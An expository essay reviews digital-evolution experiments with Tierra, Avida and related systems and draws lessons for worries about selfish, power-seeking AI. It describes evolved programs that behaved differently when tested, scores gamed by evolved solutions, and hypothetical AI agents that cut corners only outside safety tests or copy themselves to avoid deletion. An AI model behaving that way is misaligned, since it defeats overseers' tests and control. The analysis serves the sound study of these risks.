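Tierra's rules made parasites easy to produce. At Ray's rates of copying error, the bit flip that creates the 45-instruction parasite happens once in every 5,000 to 12,500 copies, or about once in four to ten million steps. Random flips elsewhere in memory add to the chances. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million steps of runs that could last for billions.

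Parasites also had a large advantage. The ancestor spends ten steps on each instruction it copies, so leaving out 35 instructions saves a parasite about 350 of the ancestor's 839 steps. The parasite loses nothing by this as long as a host is nearby. But the advantage depends on how Tierra divides processor time. If programs got time in proportion to their length, the parasite would have less to copy but also less time to copy it.

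Ray had not planned any of this, but the result is less surprising given how he designed jumps in Tierra. Taylor and Hallam (1997) noted in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* that control can pass to a nearby program just as easily as to another part of the same program, which made parasites possible.

In Ray's follow-up tests, with the mutation rate set to zero and only programs that bred true, the 45-instruction parasite still outcompeted the ancestor when ancestors were plentiful. Since there were no new mutants, its increase had to come from faster reproduction. This helps rule out mutation continually producing broken programs that happened to survive beside working ones as the whole explanation for parasites.

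When ancestors became scarce, though, most parasites had no copying code within range. Their searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The ancestors then recovered, and the cycle began again. Ray compared it to the predator-prey cycles found in ecology.

Defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma can take over completely, but a Tierran parasite cannot copy itself without a host. The parasite does not directly harm its host, because it uses its own processor to run the host's code and competes with the host only for space. Hyper-parasites and cheats are more clearly exploitative, because they take processor time that another program would have used to copy itself.

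Parasites could also help other programs survive. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When Ray repeated the run with a parasite, 16 lengths remained, counting the parasite. Later researchers have also studied parasites as a cause of complexity.

Tierra's rules also allowed programs to help each other. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with part of the copying code. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved without his intervention.

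### Replicators that arose from random code

Every program in Tierra descends from one that Ray wrote, so his design may have influenced what evolved. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) used no handwritten ancestor. The experiment began with a simulated "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in an extended version of a minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs end to end in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves again. The experimenters set no goal and gave no rewards.

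At first the programs changed one another more or less at random. But in 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. These replicators overwrote their partner's code with their own.

In one sense this is more destructive than anything in Tierra, since every new copy destroys another program. It fits the definition of a selfish trait exactly. But the soup held a fixed number of programs, and each could write only on itself and its partner, so it could copy itself only by overwriting the partner. In Tierra, Ray's memory protection prevented overwriting but let programs run each other's code, and they evolved to do so. In both systems, the form of exploitation depended closely on what the rules allowed. *Tapes Together Strong* showed that overwriting isn't the only possible outcome, even among programs of this general type.

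What happened after the takeover also differed from Tierra. *Computational Life* describes replicators competing for space, but no parasites, hyper-parasites or cheats like Ray's. One likely reason is that all the programs had the same fixed length, so a replicator that lost its copying code would still take just as long to copy.

The most varied communities appeared when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instructions of a real microprocessor, the Z80, and let programs interact only with neighbors on a grid. Several variants of an early replicator spread and coexisted in what the paper calls a sort of symbiotic ecosystem. Replicators with a more robust copying method usually displaced them later. The paper calls its evidence for such complex dynamics anecdotal.

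*Computational Life* also argued that replicators appeared mainly because programs interacted, and less because of random mutation. Members of the same Google team have since revised this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could recognize a single replicator before it spread. When programs interacted, they had to test about 5 million on average to find the first replicator, compared with about 29 million when programs were completely random. But when half the bytes in the random programs were instructions, the figure fell to 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Random changes can therefore find replicators at least as easily as interaction can. A replicator still needs interaction to take over, because without it a program cannot overwrite others.

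Once replicators exist, they can crowd out programs that do something useful. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave 32-byte Z80 programs mathematical problems to solve. Solving one made a program much more likely to interact with another program, but replicators eventually overwrote any program that couldn't copy itself, however good it was at mathematics. The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of problems solved fell. That number recovered when replicators evolved that needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for solving problems. In this case, copying and usefulness conflicted mostly because the programs had too little space for both.

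### How often parasites win

Ray's observations prove that exploitation can evolve among programs without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often it does. Ray's paper gives individual examples of parasites, social programs and cheats, but not the fraction of runs that produced each one. Ray did a systematic series of runs at eight mutation rates, but used it to measure how short the programs became.

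People also tend to retell the striking episodes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex communities appeared the first time it ran without crashing. This makes it less likely that Ray searched through many settings to find parasites. However, the story comes from a "greatest hits" collection that the organizers chose from 90 submissions for their surprising results, and nobody would have submitted a run in which the programs only copied themselves.

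The physicist Christoph Adami described a related problem in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. He warned that researchers may adjust a system until it produces patterns they find interesting and then treat those settings as standard. Avida, a descendant of Tierra that Adami helped develop, began with a deliberately simpler design in which programs had very little influence on one another's evolution.

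Avida also gives reason to doubt that parasites are bound to appear. According to Spirov's 2023 review, *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, Avida had parasites only after Luis Zaman and colleagues added support for them in 2011, and the experimenter decided how much processor time they took from their hosts. The same review calls parasitism inevitable as soon as replicators exist. That may well be true where a program that loses its copying code can still use another program's, but where the rules prevent this, such a program leaves no offspring.

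Smaller differences in the rules can matter too. Taylor and Hallam built Cosmos, a system in which programs could communicate with one another only by sending messages. Its first runs differed somewhat from Tierra's, which Taylor and Hallam took as a sign that such systems are sensitive to the exact language the programs are written in.

The closest thing to an extinction rate comes from Stringmol, a system in which programs copy each other instead of themselves. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started 20 runs on a grid, using a replicator they had designed. Parasites appeared almost immediately. They could attach to a replicator and be copied by it, but could not copy it in return. They were also short, so copying them took less time. Twelve of the 20 populations died out before the experiment ended at two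 million time steps. In earlier, well-mixed versions of Stringmol, parasites could destroy the population at any time.

These numbers support the worry about selfish replicators better than Ray's examples do, but 12 out of 20 is the extinction rate for one starting program under one set of rules, not the general probability that selfishness wins. The parasites in those runs gained no lasting advantage, because they died out with their hosts.

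In the eight surviving populations, the replicators evolved defenses. One was to copy more slowly. If a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and each instruction takes one step to copy, the parasite can multiply three times as fast. If the replicator first spends 60 steps overwriting itself with its own code, producing another replicator takes 120 steps and producing a parasite takes 80, so the parasite can multiply only one and a half times as fast. In other cases, the replicator passed control to its partner partway through, and copying continued only if the partner had the code to pass control back. New parasites soon got past this check because they were usually damaged replicators that still had the necessary code.

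Hickinbotham and colleagues followed one of the surviving populations in detail. After several rounds of parasitism and defense, parasites accounted for 323 of its 5,671 reactions, or about 6%. With so few parasites left, the replicators lost some of their defenses and became shorter, and the parasites returned.

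## Copying as the only goal, and goals set by an experimenter

The parasites in Tierra and Stringmol evolved in populations where only getting copied mattered. A company choosing among AI agents wants work done, and it can refuse to copy those that misbehave. But experimenters have had the same power over digital organisms for decades, and the results have often surprised them.

### From Tierra to genetic algorithms

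Fitness can be implicit, defined by an experimenter, or somewhere in between. At the implicit end, programs copy themselves and nobody scores them. At the other end is the genetic algorithm, which engineers use to solve problems. As Ofria and Wilke describe it in *Avida*, the algorithm creates random candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps a subset chosen mainly by score, varies those, and repeats until one is good enough. A candidate might be a list of numbers that describes a lens. The algorithm does the copying, so the candidate contains no copying code for a parasite to use.

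| System | What makes the copies | What earns a variant more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The program's own code or a neighbor's | Copying quickly and avoiding errors |
| Avida without task rewards | The program's own code | Copying quickly |
| Avida with task rewards | The program's own code | Copying quickly and performing tasks the experimenter chose |
| Genetic algorithm | The experimenter's software | A high score on the experimenter's test |

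Ray had no task in mind for Tierra's programs, and Avida grew out of an attempt to give them one. In 1992, Christoph Adami wanted the programs to evolve solutions to mathematical problems without telling them how. If a program read in two numbers and later output their sum, Adami gave it extra processor time. If this bonus exceeded the time the sum had taken, the program could use the difference to copy itself. This worked for simple tasks, but Tierra was awkward for controlled experiments, so in 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building Avida.

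### How Avida works

Each program in Avida runs on its own simulated computer, with its own memory. It searches only its own genome for the patterns that mark places in the code, so a program that loses its copying code can't run a neighbor's the way Tierra's parasites did. Avida places each new copy in one of a fixed number of cells, where it replaces any program already there. In the default setup, programs die only when they are replaced.

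The experimenter influences this process through merit, a number assigned to each program that sets its processor speed. A program with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. Every program starts with some merit, so it can reproduce without doing anything useful. The experimenter can raise the merit of programs that perform chosen calculations correctly. The reward is only processor time, so a program that performs these calculations but can't copy itself leaves no offspring.

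### Rewarding a complex ability

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used these rewards to study how complicated abilities evolve. They rewarded nine logic functions, each turning one or two 32-bit strings into another. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's instruction set had only one logic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, plus other instructions to coordinate them. The shortest program the team could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

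The two easiest functions each doubled a program's speed. Harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, but the rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine would run about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

The team started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give it even the easiest function. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the original program's speed.

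EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The programs that first performed it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but their lineages had already gone through at least 50 steps of mutation. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation that produced EQU would have reduced the program's fitness without the reward for EQU, because the mutation usually damaged simpler functions and often slowed copying.

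When Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU, compared with 46% when all nine functions earned rewards. That difference may be due to chance. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations produced more genomes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. They produced more because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

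The reward for EQU was as large as before, but a reward can't affect selection until some program earns it. Until then, the 50 populations evolved as they would have in Avida without task rewards, where only copying counts. The experimenters' goal therefore had no influence on what evolved.

### A test that changed what it tested

Ofria met a different difficulty when he tried to select against faster copying. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was studying how digital organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, and programs that evolved to copy themselves faster would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

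Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, then reproduced faster than their parents in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

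Variation and a filter were enough to produce it, without any intention to deceive. A mutant that copies faster on every input fails the test, and the system deletes it. A mutant that copies no faster survives but has no advantage. A mutant that copies faster on most inputs, but happens to stall on the test inputs, survives with an advantage. Such mutants may be extremely rare, but the test removes their fastest competitors. If one of them left 10% more copies per generation than the other programs, its descendants could make up half of a population of 3,600 in about 86 generations. Any later mutation that made the stall more reliable would spread for the same reason.

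Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow when tested. The system tested programs only when they mutated, so one that passed could hand the trait on to exact copies without another test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

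Hendrycks gives the similar example of Volkswagen's emissions software, but engineers designed that software to cheat. Ofria's programs show that selection can produce the same pattern without a designer. This supports Hendrycks's warning that testing may not weed out bad agents, but it is one anecdote, with no count of how many populations evolved the trick. The experiment's design also made fast copying an advantage in the population and fatal in the test, so the most successful program was bound to behave differently in the two places.

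### Scores that miss their target

In a genetic algorithm, a candidate can't gain anything by copying itself faster, but it can gain from a badly chosen score. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises the people who use it. Their examples include the following:

- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would evolve to walk or crawl. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over.
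- GenProg, software that repairs other programs by evolving them, worked on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.
- Researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were poisonous. But food and poison always appeared alternately, so networks evolved that alternated between eating and not eating and ignored what was in front of them.
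- In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, an evolved player made moves absurdly far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Only the tic-tac-toe player gained by harming its rivals. The others found easier ways to score. In another repair experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. The deletion helped the candidate's rivals as much as itself, so it was not a selfish trait in the evolutionary sense, even though it looks like sabotage.

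Sometimes the fault was an ordinary bug. Adami recalls in *Digital Evolution*, an article about Avida, that the team would leave an early version running overnight and the next morning find "weird things" caused by programming errors.

Experimenters could usually fix the scoring once they saw what had gone wrong. Sims gave the creatures time to fall before measuring their speed, and the neural-network researchers shuffled the food and poison. But a fix could expose another flaw. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to prevent this, got another physically impossible result, and ended the collaboration.

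Implicit selection continues even when an experimenter assigns scores. In early experiments with evolving computer programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing, although nobody had rewarded length. Suppose two programs earn the same score, but one has 100 essential instructions and the other has the same 100 plus 100 useless ones. A random change to one instruction always hits essential code in the short program, but only half the time in the long one. The long program's offspring therefore keep its score more often, and long programs spread. The useless code slowed the experiments and made useful changes rarer.

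### Programs that must both copy and calculate

Cicala and colleagues combined both kinds of selection in a digital soup where programs had to evolve their own copying code and were also given mathematical problems to solve. Each problem was to compute a polynomial, such as n² + n. If a program gave the right answer for three random inputs, its chance of interacting with another program rose from 30% to as much as 100%, minus a small penalty for the processor steps it had used.

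An interaction gave a program only an opportunity to copy itself, so the reward helped only programs that could already do that. A program that copied itself but failed every test still got nearly a third as many opportunities as a successful program.

The problems also sped up the shift from bulky to compact copying code. The shift eventually happened even without them, because random changes damaged compact code less often. When the team disabled the most convenient instructions for compact copying, populations given problems found a more complicated method, but those without problems had still not completed the shift after ten million rounds.

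The researchers also ran a version in which the system copied the programs, so that programs needed no copying code. Both versions solved the linear problems in most runs, but they differed on the harder ones:

| Problems | Runs solving each, programs copy themselves | Runs solving each, system copies them |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

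With 2,000 runs of each version, chance can't explain these gaps. Programs were more useful when they didn't control their own reproduction. This was partly due to features specific to this system, where the programs gained space in a very small memory and the system copied them without errors. A large AI model would need little of its capacity to store a few copying instructions.

Some of these programs also behaved differently when tested. One of the processor's storage slots always held zero during interactions, but during the test it held the input number, which was nonzero in 15 cases out of 16. The experimenters hadn't meant this as a signal, but in a minority of runs, programs evolved that used it to halt or skip their copying code only during the test. Copying was pointless there because the system discarded the copy, and the 32 to 46 steps it took reduced a program's chance of interacting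 by two or three percentage points at the standard penalty.

Selection acted on even this small saving. But here the difference in behavior did no harm, because the programs gave the quick, correct answers the test was meant to reward. In Ofria's experiment such a difference mattered because he was using the test to predict how the programs would behave elsewhere.

### When the goal is combat

Some experimenters reward aggression directly. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise programs for the game Core War, in which each program tries to crash its opponents. At every moment of a battle, the surviving programs shared a fixed reward. In a duel, two programs that both lasted to the end scored 1 each, but if one destroyed the other halfway through, it scored 1.5 and the other scored 0.5. In each round, the team searched for a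 program that did well against all the previous winners. Over 96 runs, the winners became better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before, and one winner beat 80% of them. The winners also behaved more and more alike, although their code stayed different. The results show how effective such a search can be, but they don't show that selection favors aggression, because the score rewarded programs for eliminating others.

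### What the standard of selection controls

An experimenter who controls selection can change which traits spread. Lenski and colleagues rewarded an ability that would usually have been a handicap without the reward, and it spread. Avida gives each program its own memory, which prevented the kind of parasitism that Ray saw in Tierra. A genetic algorithm gives its candidates no control over copying at all. If humans keep this much control over AI, as in the breeder scenario, they don't have to accept whatever copies itself best.

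A standard selects for what it measures, in the place where it measures it. Suppose customers keep the AI agents that finish tasks fastest, and a safety test before release removes those that cut corners. Customers would then favor agents that the test removes, a conflict like the one between the population and the test in Ofria's experiment. An agent that cuts corners only outside the test would do better than both a careful agent and an openly careless one. Such an agent might never arise, since it would need a cue to distinguish the test from ordinary use, and if it did arise, developers might notice it. The obvious remedy is Ofria's, to measure behavior where the copying happens. He could do this because Avida gave him the exact copying rate of every program, but developers have no comparably exact measure of whether an agent is honest.

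## Whether selection prefers fast copying to complex abilities

Hendrycks fears AI agents that are capable as well as selfish. But abilities usually slow copying, because a program that contains code for them has more to copy. In Avida, programs evolved the hardest logic function only when experimenters also rewarded easier ones. If only copying speed matters, selection may even remove abilities that a replicator already has, as biologists saw happen to a virus in the 1960s.

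### The virus that lost its genes

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. To multiply, it needs a replicase, an enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) supplied the enzyme in a test tube without bacteria. They asked what would happen to the RNA molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical ...", as fast as possible.

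They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved 8% of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Molecules that finished copying sooner made up more of each sample. To keep favoring the fastest molecules, they shortened the time in each tube in stages, to five minutes.

RNA produced after the fourth transfer could no longer infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their length. The Linda Hall Library, a science library, reports that they shrank from 4,200 bases (the units of RNA) to about 700. The lost RNA probably included the genes for the virus's protein coat and for its part of the replicase, which were useless in a tube that already contained that enzyme.

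The final mixture produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original virus did. Since each molecule was about a sixth as long, the mixture made new molecules 15 times as fast. Mills and colleagues inferred that the molecules had also become better at interacting with the enzyme. The enzyme cannot finish copying random fragments of the viral RNA, so selection must have kept whatever the enzyme needed for copying.

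### What a 10% difference in speed does

Small differences in copying time add up quickly. Suppose one replicator copies itself in 10 minutes and another takes 11 because it has an extra ability. They start in equal numbers and none of them die. After 110 minutes, the faster one has doubled 11 times and the slower one 10 times, so the faster one is twice as common. This ratio doubles every 110 minutes. After 1,100 minutes, or 110 generations of the faster replicator, it is 1,024 to 1, and after 220 generations it is more than a million to 1.

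A program that needs 10% more steps to copy itself can reproduce as fast as a simpler one if its extra ability earns it 10% more processor time. In Avida's usual reward scheme, even the easiest function doubles a program's speed, so a program could take almost twice as many steps to reproduce and still finish sooner than one without the function. Without a reward, performing the function only slows reproduction.

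### How programs shrank in Tierra

Tierra offered no such rewards, and under its usual rules short programs had the advantage. Ray found that mutating one program in four per generation made them shrink fastest without endangering the population. He repeated the run at this rate, changing only the random numbers, and each population reached a length at which it could not shrink further. The shortest was 22 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80, while other runs stopped at 27 or 30.

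The 22-instruction program was 5.75 times as efficient as its 80-instruction ancestor, reproducing in 146 steps instead of 839. Most of the gain came from having less to copy, but the program also used fewer steps per instruction in its genome, about 6.6 instead of 10.5. The ancestor had a lot of room for improvement, since 48 of its instructions only formed the patterns that mark places in the code, and Ray had originally written it for debugging the system.

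Selection for speed sometimes produced more intricate code. The ancestor copies itself by repeating a loop. Each pass copies one instruction, updates the program's position and a counter, checks whether the copy is finished, and jumps back to the start. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions before each check and jump, so it needed only 12 checks to copy itself instead of 36. Programmers call this technique unrolling the loop. The program spent 6 steps on each instruction it copied, compared with the ancestor's 10. Ray considered its algorithm much more complex than the ancestor's, though the program was less than half as long.

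The shrinking also depended on how Tierra divided processor time. When Ray gave programs time in proportion to their length, they stayed at 80 to 90 instructions for at least 178 million steps, and in one run for 1.44 billion. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. In a run that favored long programs, some grew past 23,000 instructions. But longer programs aren't necessarily more capable, and Ray acknowledged that none of his programs did useful work.

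### When abilities pay

Selection for speed can also make it harder to evolve abilities later. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) searched a billion random Avida programs, each 15 instructions long, and found 75 that could reproduce. Of these, 62 used one copying method, 12 used another, and one combined the two.

The team started ten populations from each program and rewarded nine logic functions for 10,000 generations. They then repeated the experiment with descendants that had first spent 1,000 generations in an environment where only copying speed counted. The table gives the number of original programs that led to a new function in at least one population:

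| Copying method | Rewards from the start | After selection for speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| First method | 26 of 62 | 7 of 62 |
| Second method | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Programs using the first method could become very fast, but the mutations that sped them up took over instructions that might otherwise have become part of a calculation. The second method was harder to speed up, which left more of the program free to change. LaBar and colleagues connect this to Spiegelman's experiment, because a shrunken genome may have no room for new genes. The effect is probably strongest in tiny, fixed-length programs like these.

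When programs can grow and are rewarded for abilities, they often grow. In *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015) started 600 Avida populations from the same 20-instruction program, rewarded the nine functions, and let the populations evolve for 200,000 generations. They ran 100 populations at each of six mutation rates, which ranged from 0.25% to 10% of instructions changed during copying.

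Programs that evolved at low mutation rates were longer and performed more functions. In 87% of the cases in which a new function appeared, at least one of the program's previous 20 ancestors had gained extra code, and mutations later turned some of this code to a new use. Longer programs can take more time to reproduce, but the reward for a new function could offset even a doubling of copying time.

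At high mutation rates, programs stayed short and packed several functions into the same instructions. At the lowest rate, about 78% of the copies of a program with 100 essential instructions have no errors in those instructions. At the highest rate, only about 1 in 38,000 do, compared with 12% for a program with 20 essential instructions. Gupta and colleagues swapped the highest and lowest rates halfway through 40 more runs. Long programs then shrank and short ones grew, which confirmed that the mutation rate had caused the difference. Computers normally copy AI models exactly, so copying errors need not limit the models' complexity in this way.

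### Why faster copying can be a weakness

In Stringmol, where programs copy each other, some populations evolved slower copying as a defense against parasites. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) reports that in the populations that survived on a grid, copying slowed down while the number of programs rose. In the usual well-mixed case, copying becomes more and more efficient, and the population can then die out.

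Copying also became more complicated. In the program that started the runs, one partner contained all the code that ran, and the other was only copied. Once the partners passed control back and forth, researchers could no longer identify one stretch of code as the copying code. In response to parasites, some pairs evolved to stay attached for a long time without producing anything. This can hold a parasite back, because no other program can copy the parasite while it is attached.

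Stepney and Hickinbotham originally classified each program as a replicator, a parasite or something else. They had to give this up as the runs went on, because the same program could be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another.

These populations became more complex but copied themselves more slowly. The evidence comes only from populations that survived, and others may have died out because they didn't evolve a defense in time. However, a mathematical model in *Evolution of Protocell-embedded Molecular Computation* also predicts that replicating molecules will become slower. In the model, a molecule's overall replication rate matters much less than whether it is its competitor's host or parasite, so slower molecules can repeatedly replace faster ones.

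### Parasites and hard functions in Avida

The clearest evidence that parasites can favor complex abilities comes from a controlled experiment in Avida. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resources to reproduce. Hosts earned no more for harder functions than for easy ones, unlike in the earlier experiment by Lenski and colleagues.

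A parasite could infect a host only if they performed at least one of the same functions. The parasite then took 80% of the host's processor time. At the start, all the hosts and parasites performed only NOT, one of the two easiest functions. EQU, the hardest, evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without.

A host could escape its parasites by switching to a function that they did not perform. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is as easy as NOT. Hosts could not keep escaping by alternating between easy functions, because many parasites could perform four or five functions and so could still infect the older types of host. Hosts had to find functions that no parasite could yet perform, and these were usually harder.

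Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the parasites. They measured a host's complexity by the fewest NAND operations needed for the hardest function it performed.

| Parasites | Average complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| Evolving along with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | In between |
| Fixed mixture, taken from the middle of an earlier run | In between |
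| Changing mixture, replayed from an earlier run | In between |

The replayed parasites changed over time but did not respond to the new hosts, so a changing environment was not enough to produce the full effect. In another test, the team ran 50 rounds of keeping only one resistant host and then one parasite that could infect it. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. The pressure toward harder functions therefore seems to have depended on a varied parasite population that could still attack old types of host.

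Parasites also helped preserve an existing ability. In another experiment, every population started with hosts that could perform only EQU. Without parasites, complexity fell to about the same level as in populations that had started with NOT. With parasites, it also fell at first, as hosts escaped the parasites by switching to easier functions, but it leveled off much higher.

The experimenters had built in the link between functions and infection, so the result doesn't mean that parasites always favor complexity. It also doesn't mean that hosts became generally capable, since most performed only one function. Each additional function exposed hosts to more parasites, and the parasites evolved a wider range of abilities than the hosts did.

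### What this implies for power-seeking AI

Tierra's first parasites were simpler than their hosts, whereas the parasites in Zaman's experiment gained abilities because their hosts kept changing. Selfishness can therefore evolve alongside either more or less ability, depending partly on how well the hosts defend themselves.

Gathering resources doesn't always require much capability either. Ray's 36-instruction program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time. This added three steps to each pass through its copying loop, so it used six steps per copied instruction instead of five, but the doubled processor time more than made up for the extra steps.

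These experiments give little support to the idea that unguided competition will turn simple replicators into sophisticated power-seekers. If selection rewards only copying, it tends to remove whatever doesn't help a replicator copy itself. Complex abilities are more likely to evolve when they help replicators get resources or defend against rivals, and even then the abilities may be narrow.

This is less reassuring for AI than for digital organisms, because developers make AI agents capable from the start and customers pay for their abilities. An agent that began copying itself outside human control would already have those abilities. Spiegelman's virus and the EQU hosts without parasites suggest that selection might not preserve them if the agent could get computing power without using them. But if it had to earn money, break into computers or avoid deletion, many of the same abilities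 could help it make more copies. Human attempts to remove such agents might then favor the most capable ones, much as parasites favored hosts that could perform harder functions.

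## Relatedness and group selection among digital organisms

Selection among programs has produced more than parasites and cheats. Hamilton's rule predicts that programs will evolve to help others, even when doing so harms them, if enough of the help reaches carriers of the same trait. Ray never tested this in Tierra, but researchers later tested it in Avida under controlled conditions. They added an instruction that harms the program that runs it but benefits some others, varied which programs benefited, and counted how often evolved programs ran it.

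### Programs that explode

Some *E. coli* bacteria produce a toxin until they burst, and the toxin kills neighbors that lack resistance to it. The dead bacterium's relatives are usually resistant, so they survive and have fewer competitors. In 2004, Goings, Clune, Ofria and Pennock gave Avida programs an instruction with a similar effect. Each time a program ran the instruction, it had a 5% chance of exploding, which killed the program and unrelated programs around it.

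Programs evolved to use the instruction. Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014) report in *More Bang For Your Buck* that this was most likely where a program's neighbors were probably its relatives, and less likely in a well-mixed population, where relatives were scattered at random.

Explosions also benefit cheats, which never explode themselves but resemble an exploding relative closely enough to survive the blast and gain from the extra space. In *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*, Goings and colleagues found that these cheats could outcompete the altruists, but that altruism could survive them under some conditions.

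In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues used a thought experiment to explain how cheats of this kind might spread and then decline. Suppose a cheat appears in a large family of altruists that help only close relatives. The cheat's nearest relatives help it and get nothing back, so its descendants gradually replace them. The cheats' only close relatives are then other cheats, so nobody helps them. The more distant altruists still help one another, so they reproduce faster and replace the cheats. This works only if the altruists don't help more distant relatives, because otherwise the cheats would keep receiving help.

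Johnson and colleagues studied another weakness of exploding: the sacrifice achieves nothing if all the neighbors are relatives. They let programs sense what share of the surrounding cells held relatives, defined as programs that differed from them in at most three instructions. A program could then explode only when that share was low. After about 3,000 generations, the median number of uses per program was 2.00 for the conditional explosion instruction, 1.03 for the sensing instruction, and 0.04 for an instruction that did nothing, which served as a baseline for the effect of mutation. Programs that could sense their relatives killed more competitors per explosion and outcompeted programs that exploded without sensing relatives.

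These explosions are altruistic, because they kill the program that explodes and help its relatives reproduce, but they help only by killing unrelated programs. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness includes favoring one's own kind, and the explosions are an extreme case of that. Selection for altruism within a family of programs made the family more dangerous to unrelated programs.

### Helping relatives or harming rivals

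Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, compared an instruction that helps relatives with one that harms non-relatives. They wanted to know whether benefits to relatives alone could cause single-celled organisms to evolve to destroy themselves. Some biologists had suggested that such deaths were a malfunction or a side effect of a useful trait.

Both instructions had a 5% chance of killing the program that ran them, and both affected programs up to two cells away, at most 24 neighbors. The helping instruction multiplied the processing speed of relatives by five, while the harming instruction divided the speed of non-relatives by five. Both changes took effect in the neighbors' offspring. The team had turned off Avida's usual rewards for tasks, so programs had no other way to change their speed. In the control runs, the instruction could still kill the program that ran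 it but had no effect on its neighbors. Each treatment had 30 populations, which evolved for about 2,000 generations.

By the end, 12.52% of programs ran the helping instruction and 7.11% ran the harming one, compared with 0.09% in the controls. Mutation alone can't explain the difference, because the controls had the same mutations and the same risk of death.

Vostinar and colleagues then varied how many of a program's 100 instructions could differ before Avida stopped treating a neighbor as a relative:

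| Differences allowed | Programs that ran the helping instruction | Programs that ran the harming instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

(The setting of three seems to be the one used in the main comparison, for which the paper gives 12.52% instead of 10.32%.)

When Avida allowed up to 100 differences between relatives, every program counted as a relative, so a dying program helped all its neighbors. Early in these runs, at time step 2,000, the average death helped about 18 programs that lacked the instruction for giving this help. With a limit of three differences, it helped fewer than five such programs. Offspring always landed next to their parents in this experiment, so many neighbors really were relatives, but that was not enough to sustain indiscriminate help.

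A limit that was too strict also kept help from some relatives. When the trait was new, the average death helped about 20 neighbors if Avida allowed three differences, but only about seven if it allowed none. The best rule for helpers therefore had to let help reach many relatives while excluding most cheats.

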